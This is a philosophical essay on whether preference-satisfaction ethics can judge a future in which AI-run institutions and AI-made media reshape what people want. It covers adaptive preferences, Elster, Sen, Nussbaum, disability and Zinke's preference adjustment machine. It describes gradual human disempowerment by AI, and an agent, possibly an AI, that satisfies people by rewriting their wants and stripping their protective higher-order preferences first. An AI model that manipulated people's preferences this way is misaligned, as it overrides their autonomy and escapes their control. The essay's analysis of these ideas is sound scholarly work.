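# Whose preferences count when AI changes what people want

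## Why changing preferences are a problem for a preference view

A preference view is an ethical theory that says outcomes are good or bad only because they satisfy or frustrate someone's preferences. Philosophers have long known that such theories run into difficulty when people's preferences change, and advanced AI could change preferences on a very large scale. Suppose that most people alive today want humanity to direct its own future, with people deciding together how their institutions develop. They want this for their descendants as well as for themselves. Over several decades, AI systems take over most of the decisions in companies, ministries, courts and newsrooms, without anyone seizing power or going hungry. A century later, the great-grandchildren of today's adults are healthy, busy and content, and they do not care whether humans or AI systems make the decisions.

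The great-grandchildren's contentment matters here. If they were frightened or poor, the outcome would be bad on any preference view because it would frustrate many of their own wants, and nobody would need to ask whether human self-direction mattered. Since they are content, the open question is whether the loss of self-direction counts against a world in which no living person minds it.

### How institutions could come to need people less

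The first half of this story follows *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which argues that humanity could lose its influence because of AI without a sudden takeover and without any AI system plotting against people. The paper starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well so far because none of them could run without human participation. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work, for example, has an incentive to give them some representation. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies, that incentive would be much weaker. The same holds wherever machines become more competitive than people. Decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose out to their competitors.

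The argument bears on preferences most directly through culture. Kulveit and colleagues include artistic creation and companionship, along with labour and decision-making, among the functions in which machines could displace people. Children learn what to want partly from songs, stories and talk, and until now other people have made nearly all of these. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of media companies that use AI to make increasingly addictive entertainment, which reshapes what people want and becomes a means of swaying political outcomes. Pressures in one domain also affect others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use their wealth to influence both policy and public opinion, and governments may gain unprecedented influence over culture just as their reasons to represent citizens weaken. People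 in that position might lose the means to object, and later they might no longer want to.

This scenario is supported by argument, not observation. The version that Kulveit and colleagues presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, has "Position" in its title, which marks papers that defend a viewpoint. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various forms of the scenario are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, treats gradual disempowerment as a hypothesis and identifies an assumption behind it, that AI progress will continue without interruption.

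Kulveit and colleagues also expect a worse ending than the one in the central case. They think the loss of influence could become permanent and, because human flourishing takes substantial resources, could plausibly lead to extinction. The contented great-grandchildren are closer to a possibility that 80,000 Hours mentions briefly, in which benevolent AI systems manage and fundamentally control a society of flourishing humans. 80,000 Hours distinguishes this from the danger it has in mind, a handover that happens unintentionally and "in a way that few of us would endorse". But "us" here means people living now. People born after the handover might endorse it warmly, so a preference view needs a way to decide whose endorsement counts.

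### What a preference view counts

Philosophers usually discuss preferences in connection with well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. On the simplest theory, which Chris Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), getting what one wants is good in itself for a person, failing to get it is bad in itself, and stronger desires count for more. A preference view of outcomes adds that nothing else makes an outcome good or bad. Preference utilitarianism combines this view with the aim of maximizing total satisfaction across everyone.

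In the technical sense, a preference is satisfied when what is preferred is the case, whether or not the person knows or feels it. A father who wants his daughter's plane to land safely has his preference satisfied at touchdown, even if he is asleep. So either contentment or preference satisfaction can occur without the other. The great-grandchildren might be content without knowing that something they want is not happening, and events in 2130 might satisfy or frustrate a preference about that year held by someone who died in 2060.

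Some theorists would reject that last step. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a seemingly fatal disease, strongly wanting him to recover, and never learning that he did. Parfit found it implausible that the recovery made his own life go better. Mark Overvold accordingly proposed that a desire counts toward a person's welfare only if its object cannot occur at a time when that person doesn't exist. Under that rule, nobody's welfare today could depend on who governs in 2130. Heathwood thinks the rule may exclude too much, since a fan can benefit from her team's win, which does not require her to exist. But the dispute is about what is good *for* the person who has the preference. Someone who holds a preference view of outcomes can agree that the stranger's recovery did not improve Parfit's life and still hold that satisfying his preference made the world better.

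People's actual preferences can differ from their idealised preferences, which are the ones they would have with full information and clear reflection. Heathwood gives the example of a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. He probably would not want the pie if he appreciated what it would do to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives a fuller definition from Richard Arneson, which requires full pertinent information, a calm mood and no reasoning errors. The entry also says that there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's idealised preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances.

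A higher-order preference is a preference about which preferences one has or will have. A smoker has one if she wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't want it, and so does a student who hopes that he will still care about music at fifty. Parfit imagined an offer to inject someone with an addictive drug and then supply it free every morning for life. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, the daily satisfactions could leave the person better off, yet Parfit expected few people to accept the offer. One repair is to give special weight to desires that people want to have. Heathwood objects that if only such desires counted, the theory would leave out people who never reflect on their desires, though their lives are surely not worthless. Higher-order preferences enter the central case because people today may want their descendants to govern themselves and may separately want them to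 keep wanting to do so.

### How wanting supports self-direction, and how the support goes

A preference view can make a strong case for human self-direction without calling it good in itself. Very many people want it, many of them intensely, and an outcome that removed it would frustrate all of those preferences. Heathwood describes the same argument for knowledge and friendship. Almost everyone desires them, which would explain why they seem good for everyone without appealing to any further fact about their value.

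The case depends on why people want self-direction. Heathwood gives the example of a skier who wants snow in the mountains only for her trip. If she has to cancel, the snow does her no good, and for this reason most theorists count only what people want for its own sake. Some people may likewise want human control of institutions only as a means to prosperity, safety or fair treatment. If AI-run institutions delivered those things, these people would lose nothing they wanted for its own sake. The central case is hard because other people would want humans to decide even if machines decided better.

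Heathwood thinks that if a strange person has no interest whatever in friendship, it is at least as plausible to deny that friendship benefits him as to insist that it does. Much of the appeal of preference views lies in that thought, because it is hard to believe that one can do a person good by giving her something she does not care about and never will. In the central case, however, the whole population is like the strange person. If nobody living in 2130 has any preference for human self-direction, the total strength of their preferences for it is zero, and a preference view has no other basis for valuing it.

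Whether idealisation helps depends on why the great-grandchildren are indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates changes of preference that come from new beliefs from changes in a person's basic evaluations. If the great-grandchildren have learned a false history in which humans never governed anything competently, learning the truth might bring back the old wish. If they know the history and simply value other things, more information need not change their preferences. Similarly, John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who wants to spend her life counting blades of grass, may know everything relevant about her alternatives and still want to count grass.

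The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* raises a further problem. If a person would want something when fully informed but does not want it now, giving it to her now satisfies no desire she has. According to the entry, anyone who still calls it a benefit holds an objective theory of the good and uses informed desires only as evidence of what is good. James Griffin made a related complaint about caviar, which he might have loved after training his palate, but being given it without that training would have done him no favour. Self-government could likewise fail to benefit people who find it tiresome.

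Critics of preference views attribute the whole difficulty to a mistake about why people want things. *Well-Being* agrees with Aristotle that desire follows opinion, meaning that people want things because they think them good, rather than thinking them good because they will satisfy a desire. Many who want humanity to govern itself would probably say the same of their own desire. For them, self-direction will still be valuable in 2130, whatever people feel then. This reply is coherent, but it gives up the preference view, and its defenders must explain where the value comes from.

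### Losing the preference and never having had it

The phrase "people stop wanting self-direction" covers two situations that a preference view may have to treat differently.

A woman might march at thirty to keep human judges in the courts and, by seventy, after decades of living with automated ones, no longer care. For a long stretch of her life she wanted something that later failed to happen, and at thirty she may also have had a higher-order preference never to become someone who didn't care about it. Both attitudes are hers, so if a complaint can be made on behalf of her earlier self, it sets one part of her life against another.

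Her great-granddaughter, born into the same arrangements, never held the preference, so no earlier self of hers has been let down and nobody has taken away anything she wanted. The nearest case in the literature on well-being is the orphan monk, who enters a monastery's training in early childhood and can later choose to work outside as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life, so he stays, though one of them might have been better for him. His case differs from hers in that he does not know what he is declining, whereas she may have read a good deal about the age of elections and found little in it to envy. Any preference that counts against her situation belongs to other people, most of whom are dead.

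A real transition would mix the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists parents among the outside influences on preferences, so parents who had stopped caring about self-direction would be less likely to raise children who cared about it.

### Past, present or future preferences

Richard Brandt called changes in desire over time the fundamental difficulty for preference theories. A person may now want something that she did not want before and will later wish had never happened. Heathwood gives the example of a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. If he doesn't jump, he may regret it for years. His earlier and later preferences would then favor jumping, while his preference on the day is against it.

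Applying this to the central case requires a fixed date, because what counts as "past" or "future" depends on when someone is speaking. The date used here is 2130, when the AI-run institutions are in place and the great-grandchildren are adults.

The first answer is to count the preferences that people held in the past about 2130. Most of these people will have died by then, but the living often honour the wishes of the dead, for instance about their remains. On this answer, the preferences of people living now weigh against the arrangement, though how heavily depends on their content. Some preferences are conditional: a person wants the thing only if she still wants it when the time comes, as the would-be skydiver presumably did. A wish about one's own burial does not have this condition. We would have to find out from the people who want human self-direction today whether their wish is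 more like the skydiver's or the burial wish, and they may differ. Their wish could also depend on what their descendants want, so that they want their descendants to govern themselves only if the descendants want to.

Another answer counts only present preferences, those that people have in 2130 about 2130. R. M. Hare held a view of this form, which admits only "now-for-now and then-for-then preferences". Philosophers call the underlying rule the concurrence requirement. It says that a preference counts only if someone holds it at the time when what they prefer is the case. This rule excludes today's wishes about 2130 and anything people think about that year after it has passed. On the question of who decides, only the great-grandchildren's indifference is left.

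One can also count future preferences, those of people after 2130 who look back on it. They might be grateful that their ancestors gave up control, or they might equally regret it, as the man regrets his missed skydive. If future preferences count, that regret would count against an arrangement that troubled nobody at the time. Whether these later people are grateful or regretful will depend in part on who governs in the meantime.

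These answers can also be combined. Heathwood considers a theory that counts desires about the present and the past but ignores those about the future. Under this theory, what today's people want for 2130 would not count, but the preferences of people who look back on that year would. All these rules sort preferences by date alone, without considering how they arose. They would therefore treat the great-grandchildren's indifference the same way even if it were an adaptive preference, one they had because it fitted the only options open to them.

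## The fox and the grapes, and people who adapt to hardship

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox jumps at a bunch of grapes, cannot reach them, and walks off saying they were sour anyway. The philosopher Jon Elster drew from this story an objection to every theory that judges outcomes by what people want. He asked why the satisfaction of wants should settle what a society chooses if the wants themselves come from a process that "preempts the choice". He raised this question in his essay *Sour grapes* (1982), then reworked the essay as the third chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), which made "adaptive preference" a standard term.

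Suppose someone permanently keeps the fox away from the grapes. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects never to eat them. Since he doesn't want them, a utilitarian who judges welfare by whether wants are satisfied would find that he loses nothing. But anyone who defends the exclusion by pointing to the fox's indifference is relying on an attitude that the exclusion produced.

The fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration, as Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition. Aesop's fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, so a preference view could set his indifference aside on the ground that he would want them if he knew the truth. A fox who knows the grapes are sweet but has stopped wanting them is a harder case. He makes no mistake, and if he now positively wants not to eat grapes, he gets what he wants.

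### Two complaints about counting wants

Elster's first complaint is that a theory of this kind may give no guidance. If people's wants adapt without limit, they will end up wanting whatever they get. Every policy will then satisfy them fully, so the theory can't help anyone choose between policies. His second complaint is that the theory gives the wrong answer about the fox, who would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

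Elster works through both complaints by asking whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. He supposes that industrialisation changed what people wanted as well as what they had, and compares pre-industrial life, early industrial life and a possible later society that spreads the benefits further. He gives no figures, so the ones in this table are invented to fit his assumptions.

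| Total satisfaction, judged by | Pre-industrial life | Early industrial life | Wider prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|
| pre-industrial wants | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| industrial wants | 3 | 8 | 12 |

People living before industrialisation score 10 for satisfaction and want nothing that the other societies offer. Their grandchildren in the factory towns score only 8, because they can now imagine the life that would give them 12. Yet they would hate to go back, because with their new wants they would score 3 in the old life.

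A theorist who knows only the order of people's preferences cannot say whether industrialisation was an improvement. People with pre-industrial wants rank the old life higher, people with industrial wants rank the new life higher, and the theorist has no basis for choosing between the rankings. A theorist who can measure satisfaction and add it up would conclude that industrialisation was a mistake, because total satisfaction fell from 10 to 8. Elster finds this conclusion unacceptable. He argues that people became more frustrated but were also released from adaptive preferences, and he thinks a gain in autonomy, meaning that people's wants are their own, must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. Otherwise, he says, we might as well solve social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers".

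Elster admits that the argument has a gap, because the workers' frustration may have come from exaggerated hopes rather than higher aspirations. Researchers who studied American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely, and the sociologist Robert Merton suggested that frequent promotions had made everyone expect too much. If the factory towns were similar, a utilitarian could dismiss the frustration as the product of false beliefs, and might find that people with realistic expectations were better off. Elster doubts this, but he has "less than perfect confidence" in his replies and leaves the reader to judge how much the difficulty matters.

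The second complaint persuades only people who already believe that the contented fox is missing something. A convinced defender of a preference view can deny that, just as Heathwood is willing to deny that friendship benefits a man who has no interest in it. The first complaint needs no such intuition, because a theory that rates every option equally well fails at its own job. But it assumes that wants adapt "without limit". A starving fox can talk himself out of wanting grapes, but he will still be hungry. As long as some wants hold firm, a preference view can still tell better policies from worse ones. It gives no firm guidance about the particular wants that do change, or that somebody has the power to change.

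### How wants come to fit what people can get

Someone's wants can match her options without anything having gone wrong. Elster distinguishes several processes that can produce this match and objects to only some of them.

One of them is learning. A farm labourer earns less than a factory worker but prefers the countryside, so moving him to the city seems to make him worse off. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a man who is reluctant to move at first may not always dislike the city. Elster considers two reasons the labourer might come to prefer it. He may have learned what city life is like, in which case he will go on preferring it even if he has to return to the farm, and his new preference deserves extra weight because he knows both lives. Or he may only have got used to his surroundings, so that a year back on the farm would restore his old taste. His preference then depends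 on where he lives, and it gives nobody a reason to move him in either direction. Elster treats reversibility as a useful but imperfect sign of adaptation, since addictions are also hard to reverse and people can unlearn things by learning more.

A man who misses a promotion can illustrate two of the other processes. He may adapt by deciding that the top job was never worth having. Or he may engage in what Elster calls character planning, in which he recognizes that he is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately takes up interests that his less demanding job leaves time for. The planner acts on a higher-order preference about what to want, whereas adaptation happens "behind my back", driven by the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. Adaptation usually makes people think less of what they cannot have, and it tends to go so far that they want less than they could get, while planning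 usually makes them value what they can have more. For example, a husband in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him.

In manipulation, other people shape a person's wants for their own ends. Elster's example is rulers who are said to keep their subjects content with little by controlling information and schooling. He condemns deliberate manipulation outright, but he doubts that it explains much of the contentment of oppressed people. He agrees that rulers benefit from this contentment, but he thinks their subjects adapt because permanent frustration would be unbearable. He also thinks that rulers can produce such attitudes only when they are not trying to. That looks too strong as a general rule, given how much advertisers spend to shape what people want.

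Outsiders can rarely observe a want forming, so Elster also proposes indirect evidence. If a woman wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is free not to, lack of choice cannot explain why she wants it. He also suggests, tentatively, that losing some options should never reverse a person's ranking of the others. A fox who gives up on grapes may stop caring about fine differences between them, but he has no reason to switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. In another of Elster's examples, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he comes to rank being a guard above even his old freedom, and being a prisoner last. By this test, the reversal is not a sensible adjustment to losing his freedom.

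### An experiment with false feedback

Elster argued from fables and history. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, looked for the fox's reaction in six experiments with 1,304 participants in the United States and Norway. In five of the experiments, people did a practice round of a cognitive test and received good or poor feedback at random, and the sixth used feedback about academic performance. The team's Scientific American article, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, describes how they told half the participants that they had scored in the bottom 20 percent and the other half that they were in the top 20 percent. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how they would feel if the real test placed them in the top 10 percent.

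People who believed they had failed expected less happiness from a future success than people who believed they had done well. They also said their performance had little to do with who they were or with their prospects. Then everyone received a top score on the real test, and both groups were equally happy. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted, even after poor feedback, that a big improvement would please them. In the last experiment, the researchers found the same effect for pride and gratitude. Two of their studies were preregistered replications.

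This is good evidence that people talk down what they have just failed to get, but weaker evidence that they stop wanting it. A prediction about one's own happiness is a belief, and Elster separates wishful thinking, which distorts how people see their situation, from adaptation, which changes what they value. The participants' claim that the test did not matter to them comes closer to a change of values. But the change disappeared after the good news, and the experiments covered a short episode rather than a lifetime of going without.

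Hugh Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, describes Elster's fox in a way that fits these results. On his account, someone who cannot have a thing, such as a lover or a promotion, cultivates a dislike of it and habitually dwells on its defects, while the old desire survives underneath. If the thing becomes available, she drops the dislike and admits that she wanted it all along. Elster's second complaint applies only if the fox's desire has actually gone. If the desire survives, the fox still prefers to have the grapes, whatever he tells himself, and a preference view that counts his real preference implies that he should get them.

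### What is wrong with an adaptive preference

Elster answers that such a preference isn't autonomous, but he concedes that he cannot define autonomy. He treats it as whatever remains after we remove the wants that came from suspect mechanisms such as adaptation. Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, objects that this is circular, since we need to know what autonomy is to see why adaptation damages it.

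Colburn also thinks that Elster fails to separate adaptation from character planning. Elster calls adaptation a causal process, but planning has causes too. He calls it unconscious, but hunger and tiredness also arise unconsciously, and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy. Finally, Elster suggests that higher-order preferences guide the planner, while mere drives move the fox. Colburn responds with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who describes a woman brought up to obey her husband. The woman does not want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be a wife without such disobedient wishes, so she unconsciously suppresses them. Few people would call this autonomy, even though her higher-order preference guides the change.

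Colburn's replacement defines an autonomous person as someone who decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. She need not actually reflect on her aims, but if she did, she would judge them worth pursuing, and nothing would interfere with that judgement in a way that stopped the decision from being her own. One form of interference is covert influence. Colburn calls an influence covert if it explains a person's preference only while she is unaware of it.

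He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. A viewer who learns about the advertisements may still want ice cream, but she either has some other reason now or sees the craving as an intrusion. The advertisements can explain her desire only while she is unaware of them. Similarly, the fox cannot sincerely believe that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them. A character planner, by contrast, knows from the start what she is doing and why.

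This gives a principled reason to distrust Aesop's fox, which Elster's reversibility test does not. But it doesn't apply to many people one might expect it to cover. A fox who says "I can't have them, so I've stopped caring, and I'm better off for it" hides nothing from himself. Colburn describes a person who is always hungry and consciously trains herself to like cheap food so that she can eat more of it. He counts this as character planning but grants in a note that something may still be wrong with her situation. If so, hidden influence doesn't explain what is wrong. Breakey adds that many ordinary adjustments are neither blind nor carefully planned. A man who burns his old photographs and tells himself to make the best of it is shaping his own wants to some extent, and it is hard to say why that much awareness should not be enough.

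Donald Bruckner instead asks whether a person could autonomously keep a preference, however she came by it. In the wording Breakey quotes, an adaptive preference is rational if the person "would endorse it upon reflection". Breakey shows the appeal of this view with the example of Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. Now an adult and free of them, she loves the game. Stopping her from playing would do her real harm, and the ugly history of her preference would not lessen that harm.

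Friedman's obedient wife is the difficulty for this test. If she reflects, she will endorse her obedience, because her upbringing shaped both her wants and the standards she judges them by. The test could require more of her reflection, such as a vivid understanding of what other lives would be like. But the more it requires, the further it moves from anything she now wants or thinks, and hardly anyone's ordinary preferences would pass the strictest version.

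Dale Dorsey has gone further and called adaptiveness a red herring. There are good reasons to agree. Almost everyone's tastes depend partly on what was available in childhood, and nobody discounts a love of the local cooking for that reason. As Breakey notes, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum accepts that adults who no longer wish they could fly have adapted to a limitation and are better off for it. The cases that do seem troubling usually involve some other fault. Aesop's fox has a false belief, the cinema audience has been tricked, and the participants in the experiment seem to have still cared about success without admitting it. Each of these faults can also occur without adaptation. In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), Tore Sandven likewise denies that people who adjust their desires to what they can achieve must give up autonomy or rationality.

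The farm labourer's case shows why people who hold a preference view cannot dismiss adaptiveness altogether. He may have no false beliefs, and nobody has tricked him. Whether he lives in the countryside or the city, he may love living there and endorse that love. But his preferences are useless for deciding where he should live, because they would change to match the decision. So adaptiveness need not count against a person or her judgement, but it limits what other people can conclude from her preferences when they are choosing the circumstances that will shape them.

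### Women who do not complain

Sen and Nussbaum raised the problem of adaptation when writing about severe poverty. Both defend the capability approach, which assesses how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, for example whether they can be well nourished or take part in public life. If development agencies went by how satisfied people were, they might conclude that some of the poorest needed little help.

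Sen cites a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were an especially deprived group, but hardly any of them described their health as poor or indifferent, while nearly half of the widowers did. Nussbaum writes about Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and did not promote them, but she did not protest because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum also describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about their situation until a government programme began to discuss it with them.

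This kind of silence can have several causes, and a preference view can handle some of them unaided. Breakey separates true adaptation from what psychologists call learned helplessness, in which people find that nothing they do improves their lives and stop acting on their wishes. He adds learned worthlessness, in which a person comes to believe that her wishes give nobody a reason to do anything. A woman in either condition may still want more food or fairer pay as much as anyone else does, and a preference view counts that preference at full strength. Other women may not know that dirty water makes their children ill. They want healthy children, so they would want clean water if they knew, and a view that counts idealised preferences can include that. The widows, moreover, were describing their health, and someone who underrates her illness may still want very much to be well.

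People can adapt their wants to many kinds of loss, but pervasive powerlessness tends to make them passive and unhappy instead, a pattern known as learned helplessness. Breakey also suggests that this may mean everyone needs some control over their own life, whatever they have learned to expect. If so, the limits of adaptation would help separate basic needs from other wants. Whether people have a similar need for control over government is a separate question.

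The remaining case is a woman who knows the facts and believes that her wishes matter, but still does not want equal pay or an equal share of the food. The philosopher Serene Khader proposes judging such preferences mainly by their content. She is concerned with preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions hostile to flourishing, and that the person would probably give up if her conditions improved. A development worker can use this test without claiming that poor women lack autonomy or cannot reason. If a woman eats last so that her sons can eat first, the worker can treat her as a capable person making the best of bad conditions, and still conclude that her accepting too little food is no reason to leave those conditions as they are.

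Khader's test works because it relies on a good other than preference satisfaction. Suppose two women in the same village are each content with little. One has come to want less food than her body needs, and the other has come to want only plain clothes. Their preferences may be equally strong, equally well satisfied and equally the product of poverty, so on a preference view the two cases are alike. They differ on Khader's test because being properly fed is part of flourishing and having fine clothes is not, whether or not either woman agrees. Some critics of preference views argue similarly that people want self-direction because it is good. Someone who holds a preference view could accept either argument only by conceding that something besides preference satisfaction is good.

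A defender could try to reach Khader's verdicts another way. Food is necessary for almost everything else a person wants, so a woman who eats too little will be unable to satisfy many of her other preferences. This argument works well for food and health, but badly for Jayamma's wages if she has few plans that the extra money would serve, and hardly at all for things people mostly value for their own sake, such as having an equal say.

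The defender could instead build on the last part of the test and say that a preference for too little carries less weight because the woman would drop it in better conditions. This argument relies on her own later preferences and seems to need no independent idea of flourishing. But it faces the farm labourer's problem again, because we need to know whether she has learned something or merely settled into new surroundings. Elster's sign of learning offers a way to tell. If the village's clean water supply failed and the women went back to being content without it, their demand for it would have been one more adaptation. If they were furious, they would have learned what they had been missing, and a preference view could give their new preference priority without relying on a theory of the good.

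### Disabled people whom outsiders do not believe

Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they do not wish to be non-disabled. Non-disabled people often reply that disabled people say this because, like the fox in the fable, they have had to adapt. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference*, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) objects to treating disabled people's testimony this way. She has also argued that the capability approach would set aside the preferences of many physically disabled people as adaptive, although Nussbaum regards its handling of disability as one of its strengths.

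The dispute depends on how disability affects a person's life. Thomas Crawley's *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* (2022) describes two positions. On the bad-difference view, roughly, disability makes a person worse off, and on the mere-difference view, which Barnes defends, it does not. Someone who compares a contented blind woman with the fox already assumes the bad-difference view, because the comparison treats sight as being to her what the grapes were to him. But her testimony was supposed to be evidence about whether that view is right. If outsiders discount her testimony because they think blindness is bad, and then cite the lack of credible testimony to the contrary as proof that it is bad, nothing she could say would count against their view.

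Content tests are especially prone to this mistake. A list of what makes a human life go well will reflect the experience of the people who write it. If they can all see, they may include sight without asking anyone who has lived well without it. Tests of origin are only a little less prone to it. Almost any disabled person's preferences formed partly in response to what she could and could not do, but so did everyone else's. For example, a sighted man's dread of blindness may also be a product of his circumstances.

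Some people resist this testimony because they fear that if blindness does not make life worse, there would be nothing wrong with blinding someone. Barnes (2009) argues in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* that we can regard disabled people as a minority comparable with other minorities without implying that it is permissible to cause disability or withhold treatment. A preference view can support her, because a man about to lose his sight against his will has strong preferences that the loss would frustrate, and those preferences still count even if he would probably adapt in time.

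The evidence doesn't justify doubting all poor women's contentment while believing all disabled people's. Critics of the capability approach make Barnes's complaint on behalf of poor women too. They say that Western writers have been too quick to see these women as dupes and have ignored their standing as people who choose within hard limits. But some disabled people have learned to expect too little. A wheelchair user who has never been able to get into the town library, for example, may have stopped wanting to go. A fair test has to apply the same questions to both groups and allow different answers within each.

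It should first find out what the person wants, and not infer this from her lack of complaint. If Jayamma would like higher wages but thinks it pointless to ask, or if the wheelchair user would go to the library tomorrow if it had a ramp, we don't need a theory of adaptive preferences. It should then consider what each person knows. Elster gives more weight to people who have experienced both alternatives. This favours the contentment of a woman who became blind at thirty over the judgement of a sighted stranger who has only imagined blindness. It also favours the village women's judgement of clean water once they have had it over their earlier indifference. We can reach both conclusions without assuming in advance that blindness or a lack of clean water is bad.

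The test should also keep questions of well-being apart from questions of justice. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Jessica Begon (2020) argues that a preference can be an unreliable guide to just policy and still be a reliable guide to the person's own interests. She regards adaptive preferences of both sorts as non-autonomous, but only those that mislead a person about her own well-being as irrational. On this view, a wheelchair user may be right that her life is going well, and the town may still owe her a ramp. Jayamma may be right that a quarrel with her employer would do her no good, and her wages may still be unfair. Critics can object to the library and the kiln without telling either woman that she has misunderstood her own life. A defender of a preference view can accept this distinction, but must explain where the claims of justice come from. If neither woman wants the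 change, the defender must appeal to what other people want or to something besides preferences.

Where possible, the most respectful check is to offer people the alternative and see whether they take it. If the kiln offers equal pay and the town builds the ramp, then by Elster's own criterion, lack of choice no longer explains the preferences of people who know about these options and decline them. This check is limited, because Friedman's obedient wife might turn down every offer and some alternatives take years to appreciate. Other alternatives do not exist. For example, many people who were born blind cannot gain sight through surgery, so no one can compare their lives with and without sight from experience. Their own account is then the best evidence of how their lives go, and an outsider who rejects it needs a reason that does not come from these people's preferences.

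## A machine that satisfies preferences by changing them

Elster's fox gave up wanting grapes without anyone planning it, but someone who holds a preference view could have a reason to plan such changes. One way to satisfy a preference is to change the world to fit it, and another is to change the preference to fit the world. If Ann has a banana but would prefer an apple, we can fetch her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. Any person or AI system that aims to satisfy preferences and can influence what people want has both options.

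Alexandra Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that preference utilitarians usually assume we should satisfy preferences by changing the world, not by changing the preferences. If Ben is starving, we should give him food, not make him want to die. But the basic theory ranks actions only by the total preference satisfaction they produce, so it gives no reason to favour either method. Zinke argues that a plausible version must sometimes allow changing preferences, and asks whether preference utilitarians can set any limit on this.

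### When changing the preference seems right

In one of Zinke's cases, Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents can't fulfil her wish, so Zinke thinks they should try to change it, perhaps by encouraging an interest in painting or sport, or by introducing her to punk music. In another case, Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants to go to the mountains and he wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and are determined to go together, so they can't both get what they want unless at least one of them changes their preference.

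These cases are persuasive partly because the methods are mild. Parents who offer painting lessons show Ann something new, and she can still decide that she would rather sing badly. If they slipped her a pill that removed her wish to sing, far fewer people would approve, though the gain in satisfaction could be the same. The honeymoon may not require a change of preference, since Ann could still prefer the mountains but go to the sea because she cares more about being with Ben. The cases show that it can be good for someone's preferences to change, but not that the extra satisfaction is what makes it good.

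### The preference adjustment machine

Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, Ann will passionately want it to be even. Once everyone is plugged in, they all want the world exactly as it is, and the existing population could not have more preference satisfaction. A utilitarian who doesn't care how satisfaction comes about would have a duty to plug in herself and everyone else. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, but she grants that readers who accept it have no problem to solve.

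An example shows why the machine does so well. Suppose Nora wants to live by the sea (strength 2), and she does. She also wants to speak Italian (3), own a dog (4) and publish a novel (5), but she hasn't done any of these yet. The total strength of her satisfied wants is 2. Publishing the novel would raise it to 7. The machine would raise it to 40 by replacing all four wants with four others, each of strength 10 and already satisfied.

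| What happens to Nora | Strength of satisfied wants | Strength of frustrated wants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2 | 12 |
| She publishes her novel | 7 | 7 |
| She gets everything she wants | 14 | 0 |
| Someone removes her three unmet wants | 2 | 0 |
| The machine replaces all four wants | 40 | 0 |

The machine would do well even without creating such strong wants. Suppose it has to keep the number and strength of Nora's wants and can change only what they are for. It would then leave her with satisfied wants of strength 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14, the same total as if all her original wishes came true. On a theory that counts only totals, making Nora want other things would therefore be as good as giving her what she wants. Zinke finds a machine with a similar restriction, which changes existing preferences but creates no new ones, just as hard to accept. If the machine ran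 continuously, it would also bring about the situation that worried Elster, in which wants adapt without limit and so give no guidance.

### Preferences against being changed

Nora could object that she doesn't want anyone to tamper with her wish to write. This is a higher-order preference, and using the machine on her would seem to frustrate it. Zinke says she has a very strong preference that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today. If most people have strong preferences of this kind, changing what they want will usually reduce overall satisfaction.

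Zinke's answer is to change the highest preferences first. Before removing Nora's wish to write, the machine's operator removes her wish that nobody interfere with it. If Nora has a further preference that protects this one, the operator starts there, and if the levels go on forever, the operator changes the preferences at every level at once. By the time the operator removes the wish to write, Nora has no preference against losing it. Zinke mentions one possible exception, a preference that nobody interfere with *this very preference*. Nobody can remove it without violating it, but other satisfactions could still outweigh it. If Nora had such a preference with strength 6, the operator would be weighing 6 against 40.

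This answer depends on the concurrence requirement, the rule that a preference counts only if someone holds it when the thing they want is the case. Nora wanted her wish to write to be safe next month, whether or not she would still care by then. If past preferences count, the machine still frustrates hers, even if it removes that preference first. But this is only one reason against the change, and the operator can outweigh it by making the new wants stronger.

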